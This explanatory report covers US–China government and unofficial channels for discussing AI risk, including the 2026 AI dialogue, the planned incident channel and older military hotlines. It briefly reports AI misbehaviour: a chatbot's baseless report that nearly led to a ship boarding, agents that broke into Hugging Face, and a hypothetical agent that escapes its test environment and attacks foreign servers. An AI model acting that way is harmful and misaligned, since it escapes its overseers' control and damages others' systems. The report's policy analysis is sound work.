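# Dialogue between Western and Chinese experts and officials on the risks of emerging technology, and why there is so little of it

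## What is a dialogue channel, and why do rival states keep them?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and an accident or misuse in either country can harm the other. As of December 2026, their governments have restarted official talks on AI after a break of more than two years. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Unofficial dialogues are few. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, which found twelve between China and the West. Joint research by American and Chinese scientists has declined.

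A dialogue channel is a standing arrangement through which people in two countries exchange information about the risks of emerging technology. It can be a negotiation between ministries, a yearly seminar of professors, a telephone line between defence ministries or a shared research project.

### Why one country's accident reaches another

The technologies in question are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. An AI model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software for engineers to repair will find the same flaw for an extortionist. A laboratory that learns how a virus spreads in order to design a vaccine also learns something about making the virus spread faster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, lists dual use among the features that AI shares with nuclear technology.

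In the spring of 2026, an AI error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, according to CNN, which had four sources for the story. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about the ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship, and the operation stopped only when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, retells the story. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry claimed to know nothing about it.

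The biological example dates from 1977, when an H1N1 influenza strain reappeared in China and the Soviet Union after an absence of about twenty years and then spread around the world. Influenza viruses normally mutate from season to season, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory freezer, through an accident or a vaccine trial. Nobody has established which of the two it was, or in which country it happened. Both sides now also worry about a deliberate release. R. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in an AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says that Chinese experts are among those who have raised the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

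Tools also cross borders when they are stolen or published. An AI model's working part is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies it gets the model's capability without the safeguards the developer ran alongside it. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

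### Who is in the room

Diplomats classify channels by who takes part. The terms date from 1981, when the American diplomat Joseph Montville distinguished official diplomacy, "Track One", from "Track Two", his name for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012) traces the history of the term and its offshoot, Track 1.5. Two other kinds of contact, crisis channels and scientific collaboration, have no track number.

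| Channel | Who takes part | What they can decide | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Serving officials who speak for their governments | Agreements and official commitments | Think aloud without the risk of committing their government |
| Track 1.5 | Serving officials, usually in a personal capacity, with outside experts | Nothing binding; officials take ideas home | Commit either government |
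| Track 2 | Scholars, former officials, scientists and industry experts without government authority | Their own joint statements and research | Speak for a government |
| Crisis channel | Leaders, commanders or duty officers, in an emergency | Immediate steps to stop an escalation | Make the other side answer |
| Scientific collaboration | Researchers at universities, institutes and companies | What they study and publish, within export and security rules | Negotiate anything |

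Dialogue rarely combines authority with candour. In Track 1, an official speaks from positions the government has already settled. In Track 1.5, the same official can go beyond the talking points, try out an idea before it enters the policy process and learn how the other government sees a policy. Such meetings can also continue when official talks break down, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, at the third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing in August 2026. The agenda included AI, political trust and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

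People in Track 2 usually know their government's position but have no duty to defend it. Edelman says its appeal is that governments keep "total deniability" and can pick up an idea or walk away from it. Participants can also spend a hundred hours discussing one problem, which serving officials don't have time to do. These discussions matter little if nobody in office hears the results, and USIP finds that Tracks 1.5 and 2 do best with some link to formal policymaking. But Fraser notes that a Track 2 group that moves too close to officials loses the independence that made it useful.

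A crisis channel lets governments reach each other quickly, but it works only if the other side answers. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for such moments. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

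Scientific collaboration is hardly diplomacy. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that academics often work with someone in a rival country simply because that person has expertise they need. Collaboration helps dialogue mostly as a by-product, by giving each side people who can judge the other's work and know whom to call.

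### Why rivals talk

Edelman describes the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue as resting on mutual interest, without mutual trust. The interests are fairly specific.

The most urgent purpose is warning. A government that finds damage in its networks, or hears that foreign troops are about to board one of its ships, has to guess whether it faces an attack, a mistake or the work of criminals. A prompt message can settle the question if the recipient believes it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent gave this as one purpose of the new talks, describing a direct line on which the two sides would alert each other to serious AI incidents. The article on Huxiu suggests that the cargo ship prompted the idea, because CNN published its story on 18 September, negotiators met on 20 September and the agreement appeared on 26 September.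 Neither government has made that connection. The presidents had already agreed in May to open an AI dialogue, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina, so the ship could at most explain the incident channel.

Misreadings of intent build up more slowly. Kimmel reports that Chinese state media accuse Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, while Washington is unsure what Beijing wants from talks. Shared terms can also be misread. When President Xi Jinping calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign interference. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has produced a glossary of AI terms to address such problems, one of several joint efforts that China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes. Armed forces have tried to reduce misreadings in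 other ways. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, member states let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory.

Rivals may also share safety methods because they think a careless competitor endangers everyone. This can be risky, since some safety techniques also make a model more capable, and tests for dangerous biological knowledge involve information that governments keep secret. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes the risk of spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems from the risk of revealing how capable one's own systems are. It recommends subjects that avoid both, such as what developers have learned from assessing risks before a release or from letting outsiders audit a model.

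Talks also prepare agreements. Cooperation between rivals typically begins with sustained dialogue that identifies shared interests (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). It is unclear how much agreement such talks can produce. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from Track 2 and AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software, while the other group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Thirteen people from one man's professional circle are weak evidence, but it would be unsurprising if experience of negotiating agreements made the former officials less hopeful.

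Some motives for dialogue have nothing to do with reducing risk. A government may want something to announce in a summit communiqué, to look like a responsible power, or to delay binding rules. Kimmel grants that both Washington and Beijing could have reasons to talk without acting.

### The Soviet precedent

The usual evidence that such talks can work comes from the Cold War. In 1957 scientists from both blocs met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in response to a manifesto by Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others, and a long series of meetings followed. According to Fraser, the Nobel committee awarded the Pugwash Conferences its 1995 peace prize and credited them with groundwork on treaties from the Partial Test Ban of 1963 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Prize committees tend to be generous to their laureates, though, and scholars still disagree about whether anyone can measure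 the success of Track 2. Influence is easier to trace in the Dartmouth Conferences, a US–Soviet series that began in 1960. The organisers chose people with both knowledge and political standing, and some of the Russian delegates later advised Mikhail Gorbachev, whose new approach to the United States drew partly on their papers.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the following June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link. In the early 1960s the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a warhead without authority. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons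 secrets. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests on site.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) presents Pugwash as an example for AI scientists. The comparison fails first on ownership, because AI is, as Edelman observes, a private-sector invention on which no state has a monopoly. The leaders at the two ends of the 1963 hotline controlled the arsenals they were discussing, but an AI accident may begin inside a company whose engineers know of it well before any official does. The usefulness of a line between two governments therefore depends on how well each government communicates with its own companies.

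Hatz notes further differences between AI and nuclear weapons, including that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, that its development is hard to detect from outside, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Training a model leaves no trace comparable to the seismic waves from an underground nuclear explosion, which instruments on other continents can detect. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the permissive action link. Hatz summarises Jeffrey Ding's historical study of nuclear safety assistance, which found that sharing more complex safety technology took more trust and closer technical work, because each side risked exposing secrets. Hatz still defends the comparison because it is useful to learn that a nuclear remedy will not transfer. A modest lesson does carry over, which is that two governments that deeply distrusted each other kept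 talking about accidents and sometimes acted on what they heard.

### What makes a channel thin

A channel can exist on paper and do almost nothing. Five tests separate a thin one from a working one.

1. Frequency: how often do the same people meet? Before the 2026 restart the last official US–China dialogue on AI was in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. A crisis channel is an exception, since it can lie idle for years and remain sound if the operators test it.

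2. Survival through political crises. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Joint research on AI governance, by contrast, outlasted a freeze that climate and arms-control channels did not, according to China Focus, partly because a dense network of personal ties held it together.

3. Technical knowledge in the room. Some Americans complained after the 2024 meeting, held in Geneva, that China had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials and that the discussion barely touched the risks of the most advanced models, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports. That is one side's version. Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former US official, calls the same meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two delegations with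 different ideas of the agenda.

4. Authority to act: can anyone present change what a government, a laboratory or a company does? Often those who can evaluate a technology cannot decide on it, and those who can decide cannot evaluate it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds this expertise-authority gap in both capitals, neither of which has an institution that joins the technical capacity to test models with authority over national security.

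5. Number of people involved. A small circle has its merits, because trust grows when the same group meets year after year. But twelve dialogues with overlapping guest lists amount to fewer contacts than the count suggests, and a channel that rests on a handful of people can close when they retire, change employers or stop getting visas.

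## What have the US and Chinese governments set up to talk about AI?

As of early December 2026, the two governments have held one confirmed session of a new dialogue on AI and have agreed to set up an AI incident channel. They also share a position from 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that in November they reached a broader understanding on military decisions, but this does not appear in China's account. Most of the public evidence comes from readouts (the summaries each government issues after a meeting) and interviews with Bessent.

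### Geneva and Lima, 2023–24

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator.

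The two delegations reflected different purposes, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US sent people who worked on technology as a security risk, while China put the department that manages relations with the United States in charge of the talks. China treated AI somewhat as it had treated climate change, as a technical subject that could also steady the wider relationship. Its usual negotiators on AI governance did not lead, which helps explain the American complaint that the Chinese delegation lacked technical people.

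In Geneva the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on AI chips. They also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in setting global rules for AI, which the Americans did not endorse. The meeting ended without a joint statement, shared project or agreed rules. Both sides called it constructive, and Geopolitechs considers it a success of sorts that they could discuss the subject calmly.

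The governments later agreed to a second round, but it never took place, partly because Biden left office in January 2025, eight months after the first round in Geneva. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about reviving the talks, and says negotiations on AI turned to chips and computing power instead.

The US and China reached their only agreement on AI of the Biden period at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this agreement.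 The Geneva dialogue did come first, but its published summaries don't have enough detail to show whether anyone discussed nuclear weapons there.

The Lima statement is also narrow, covering only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It does not address what AI may do beforehand, such as interpreting warning data or drawing up options for a commander. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views appear in the same newsletter, thinks banning AI from nuclear command and communications systems is unrealistic. He wants the US and China to build on the statement by working out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks, and by bringing in Britain, France and Russia. Nothing public suggests that the two governments have begun to do either.

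### The restart, May to September 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, published on 17 May, dealt mainly with economic ties, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). The White House also reported agreement that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements affirmed neither point.

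Trump and Bessent both confirmed the AI dialogue on television. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that they were hard to impose while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to stop non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful models. He had a practical reason to care, because the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to repair software vulnerabilities as models such as Anthropic's Mythos grew more capable, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports.

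The two sides had somewhat different ideas of the dialogue. Bessent doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI, and he expected to start from American practices and values and then spread them to the rest of the world. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, writing that same month, wanted the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents, but warned that China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more loosely of a "race to the top" on safety. The two countries could still agree to keep dangerous models away from criminals, but these differences suggest they would have trouble agreeing on who writes the tests for evaluating models.

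Chinese scholars had proposed an incident channel before CNN's September story about the near-boarding of a Chinese ship, though that story may have sped up the negotiations. AI Safety in China reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed a way of communicating about AI-related incidents in May, and that Cai proposed something similar.

Bessent had said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington but had not settled the dates.

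The two governments discussed AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. Bessent led the US delegation, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic negotiations, led China's. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the AI session. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, He Yadong, called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The spokesperson gave AI one sentence in his briefing, after covering tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

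Bessent told CNBC on 21 September that he and He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). Bessent hoped the two sides could reach a common understanding of the main risks, and named AI agents that escape control and non-state actors, including those who operate in cyberspace. He said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

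### What Washington and Beijing announced in September

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the last evening, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, followed on 26 September with *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch of a few sentences. The two texts are so similar on AI that the governments must have negotiated the substance, but they differ in a few words.

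The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while Xinhua wrote that they had "agreed to establish" one. Both referred to a "next" meeting, so both counted the New York session as part of the series. The White House promised the next meeting "by November 2026" and Xinhua "in November". Both gave the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Both also wrote that the two governments had "agreed to establish" the incident channel.

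The more visible difference was over the technology's name. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's official name for all AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". When a reporter asked about this, China's foreign ministry replied that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to Yangcheng Pai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The ministry did not say that China would use the term or that Xi had agreed to it.

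The name could matter for the incident channel. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, and nobody has built one that all of them would recognise as such. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would carry almost no reports, whereas the administration uses the term broadly enough to cover a faulty chatbot. American officials presumably intend the broad meaning, and their Chinese counterparts presumably know it. But a duty officer deciding whether an event qualifies would need a written definition, and neither government has published one.

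Shenzhen News' *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026) reproduces the Chinese list of eight agreed points, in which AI is seventh. It adds that the two countries' armed forces would soon sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also treats the memorandum and the AI channel as separate.

### November: a speech in New York and a summit in Shenzhen

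Bessent described his plans for the dialogue on 10 November, at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said it would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release was new to the public agenda, and is one of the few topics on which the two governments could exchange something concrete.

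Reporters who covered the speech placed the incident channel at three different stages. ChinaTechNews reported Bessent as saying that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from a Russian state agency, says they were establishing it. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), from a Hong Kong broadcaster, describes both the channel and an exchange of testing standards as things the Americans hoped to build with China. Translation may account for some of these differences. None of the reports describes the channel as operating. The dialogue itself also sounded unfinished. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, written for Xinhua, Shi and Liu (2026) paraphrase Bessent as saying that the two countries were "currently establishing" it.

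Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip. Taken literally, his words describe more than one commitment. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes him first on "any military decisions", then on AI not acting autonomously in "major military actions", and then on launching no major military operation without a human. The first version would cover a defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles faster than a person can react. The last would not cover such weapons, and it would rule out very little that either country is likely to do, since human commanders already order major operations.

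China's published account contains no such agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. His proposal was about AI in general and did not mention armed forces. Unlike the English version, Xinhua's longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), lists "super intelligence" among the fields in which Trump wanted closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy. It uses this American term when summarizing Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" when summarizing Xi's.

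China's silence does not show that Bessent made the agreement up. In May the American side was silent about an AI dialogue that Beijing had announced, and the dialogue turned out to be real. Bessent had also said nine days before Shenzhen that he wanted to discuss human judgment, so the subject probably came up. Still, an understanding that one cabinet member describes on television, in several wordings, is weaker evidence than the Lima statement. The White House announced that statement in a single formal sentence, and Sun treats it as an existing consensus. If China has accepted the point for conventional forces, its defence ministry has an unpublished text to work from.

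The table sets the accounts side by side, including Bessent's speech of 10 November, because it fills gaps in the American account of Shenzhen.

| Point | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | The presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence"; the foreign ministry respects the American wording | Claimed by one side |
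| The dialogue (September) | "Established" | "Agreed to establish" | Begun, with one session on 20 September |
| Its subject (September) | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits | Agreed |
| Next round (September) | By November 2026 | In November | Agreed, but not confirmed as held |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish | Agreed, but not known to operate |
| Testing models before release (November) | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Absent from the Shenzhen readout | Proposed |
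| Human control of AI in general (November) | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Xi calls on both countries to ensure it | Proposed by both |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent reports that the presidents agreed | Absent from the Shenzhen readout | Claimed by one side |
| Closer cooperation on AI (November) | Absent from Bessent's reported remarks on Shenzhen | Trump's proposal, in Xinhua's Chinese report only | Proposed |

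### Did the November round take place, and does the channel work?

Neither government is known to have announced a November round. Xinhua's two accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not mention one, and neither do Bessent's reported remarks to CNBC. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), released on 19 November, promotes a Fox News interview in which Trump discussed China and super intelligence, but it is not a readout. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by Gilad Abiri published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, had a caption that still listed the next dialogue as due in November.

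A session could have taken place without an announcement. Bessent went to Shenzhen, and Yang and Wang list He Lifeng among the officials who sat in on the presidents' meeting, so the two heads of the dialogue were in the same city on the same day. The White House's word, "exchange", could also cover a short conversation between them, or even the summit itself. Yonhap took the September text to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. But a summit conversation that covered Taiwan, trade and drugs would be a poor substitute for a working session on model testing. Neither government has published a date and a list of participants for another session, and the New York session is the only one both have confirmed.

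Nothing is public about the incident channel beyond the agreement to create it. On the day the agreement appeared, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps and added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Some Americans have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but the governments have promised only a "communication channel", which could be a telephone line or, equally, an email address and a list of names.

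Suppose engineers at an American company discover that one of their AI agents has left its test environment and is attacking servers in China. For a warning to arrive in time, the company has to tell someone in the US government, and that official has to know that the two sides agreed to report such events. The official then needs to know which office to contact in Beijing, where it is midnight or later when it is noon in Washington. The person on duty there must believe the message and be able to reach whoever runs the servers. The governments have not publicly described any of these steps. They may have settled some of them in private, since states do not usually publish the operating rules of their emergency links.

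Bessent's remarks are the nearest thing to a list of triggers. In September he mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors. In November, according to EconoTimes, he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This would make the country where a model comes from responsible for raising the alarm, which is sensible because the developer is likely to know first. But it leaves out many cases. For example, if criminals download a publicly available Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, the developer in China may never hear of it.

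An attack in July 2026 shows how much depends on the wording. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Bessent brought up the attack in September, blaming OpenAI's management and saying that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. It is unclear whether an attack by one American company's agents on another American company would be a matter for the channel. It could be seen as an embarrassing domestic affair, or as something China would want to hear about, since the same agents could have attacked a Chinese platform and developers in China might be about to make the same mistake. A government can avoid reporting an embarrassing domestic incident more easily than another government can demand to hear about it, so a list of examples agreed in advance would probably work better than a general promise to report "serious" incidents.

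### AI inside a trade negotiation

Diplomats and security officials handled the talks in 2024. Bessent and He Lifeng, who also negotiate tariffs, farm purchases and minerals, are handling them in 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, but by September the commerce ministry was reporting on it.

Including AI in the trade talks has real advantages. Bessent and He meet repeatedly, whatever else is going on, because both countries need the talks. They are also far more senior than the officials who went to Geneva and can take a proposal straight to their presidents. The negotiation already had a venue, a calendar and a staff when AI was added, and the summits give the negotiators deadlines. This matters a lot because nobody had arranged a second Geneva meeting in two years. The Treasury's work with the banks also gives it a stake in at least one part of the subject, attacks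 on financial systems.

The drawback is that the AI talks now depend on the trade dispute. The two countries' tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November and has been extended only until January, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*. If it collapses, the negotiators could lose the meetings at which they discuss AI. Even when trade negotiations are going well, they have many other issues to cover. In a video call in early November, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pressed He Lifeng on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, according to Greer's office, while Xinhua reported Chinese concern about American trade restrictions.

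A negotiator can also treat progress on AI safety as a concession and ask for something in return. There is no evidence that either side has done so, but the arrangement makes it tempting because China wants access to chips more than anything else from the United States on AI. Keeping export controls out of the AI session was a reasonable way to avoid repeating the Geneva meeting, where the Chinese side spent part of the time objecting to them. But He Lifeng discusses trade restrictions with the same Americans in the next session. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had already accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation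 on AI while restricting high-technology exports.

Bessent could not have offered much on chips. When CNBC asked him in May about licences for Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, he said the Commerce Department made those decisions. Commerce also houses CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, so an exchange of testing methods would need people from outside the Treasury. The governments have not published a list of who attended the session in New York.

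The mismatch is greatest on military questions. Bessent announced the understanding on humans in military decisions, but neither he nor He Lifeng commands any forces, and trade negotiators have no obvious way to check whether an army has changed its procedures. The two defence establishments would have to do that through their own channels, where calls have gone unanswered in the past.

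## What do the older military, nuclear and cyber channels show?

Before they agreed to set up an AI incident channel, the United States and China created official channels for accidents at sea, military emergencies, hacking and nuclear weapons. The maritime meetings, which began under a 1998 agreement, still take place. The 2008 defence telephone link also still exists, but China has declined to use it at a tense moment. The 2015 cyber dialogue lapsed after about two years, and the nuclear consultation was held only once, in 2023.

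### Ships and aircraft: the maritime agreement of 1998

In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The crisis damaged contacts between the two armed forces, but these were close again by 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. On 19 January 1998 the two defence chiefs, William Cohen and Chi Haotian, signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement or MMCA.

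The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) provides for an annual meeting of two to three days, hosted by each country in turn. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes officers who work at sea. Specialists meet in working groups between the annual sessions, and either side can propose a special meeting on a particular problem. Both sides must agree to every agenda item. The discussions are confidential, apart from a summary signed by the heads of delegation. A side that cannot attend must give written notice, and either can leave the agreement at three months' notice. The MMCA is a way of preventing accidents and reviewing them afterwards, not a crisis channel, because it does not oblige either side to answer a call.

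Its limits became clear on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach a Chinese official who could discuss the collision, and the crew went home only after the US ambassador delivered a carefully worded letter of regret. The two sides held a special meeting under the MMCA in Guam that September.

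The meetings could not settle the dispute behind the collision. The agreement covers forces "operating in accordance with international law", and the two governments read that law differently. China says it may restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and the United States disagrees. Naval officers can therefore discuss how two aircraft should pass each other safely, but they have no authority to decide whether the American aircraft may operate there.

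The rule that both sides must agree on the agenda has also caused disputes. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not appear for a scheduled video meeting. The American commander in the Pacific said China did not honour its agreements, while the Chinese navy said the Americans had tried to impose an agenda and change the format before the two sides had agreed.

Even so, the meetings gained a concrete task in November 2014, when the two defence departments signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. NBR's *Official Statements and Documents*, a list from an American research institute, records the memorandum and a later supplement. The officers now review how well both sides have followed these rules. They last did so in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, when they held their second working group of the year alongside the annual meeting and agreed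 on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

### The defence telephone link of 2008

The United States first proposed a telephone line between the two militaries in 2003, according to SpaceWar's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*. A similar line had linked the two presidents since the late 1990s. Talks about the military line went slowly until President George W. Bush raised it with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. David Sedney, a Pentagon official, and Major General Qian Lihua signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008.

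At that point the two sides described the hotline's purpose similarly. A Pentagon spokesman said it would help them to "make contact quickly, clarify issues and avoid miscalculations", according to Defense News's *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line*. Chinese officials spoke of instant contact between defence leaders, "especially in emergencies", according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008). The Chinese ministry gave no details of the agreement. The eight-page text became public years later, when the US government printed it in its treaty series as the State Department's *Telecommunication* (2012).

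To use the link, which people call a hotline, one side asks for a secure call and the other decides whether and when to accept. In September 2015 the two militaries added a procedure for using the link to notify each other of a crisis. Notification is voluntary, though the text states that nobody can predict when a crisis will occur and encourages effective use of the telephone when one does.

Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, made the first call in April 2008, and the link has since carried planned conversations between defence leaders. These calls help the people who may one day have to talk in an emergency get to know each other, but they do not show that the link works in one.

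### The cyber commitments of 2015

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. The following summer the Obama administration prepared sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. China sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate, and on 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a set of commitments. They signed no treaty, and each government published its own account of the commitments.

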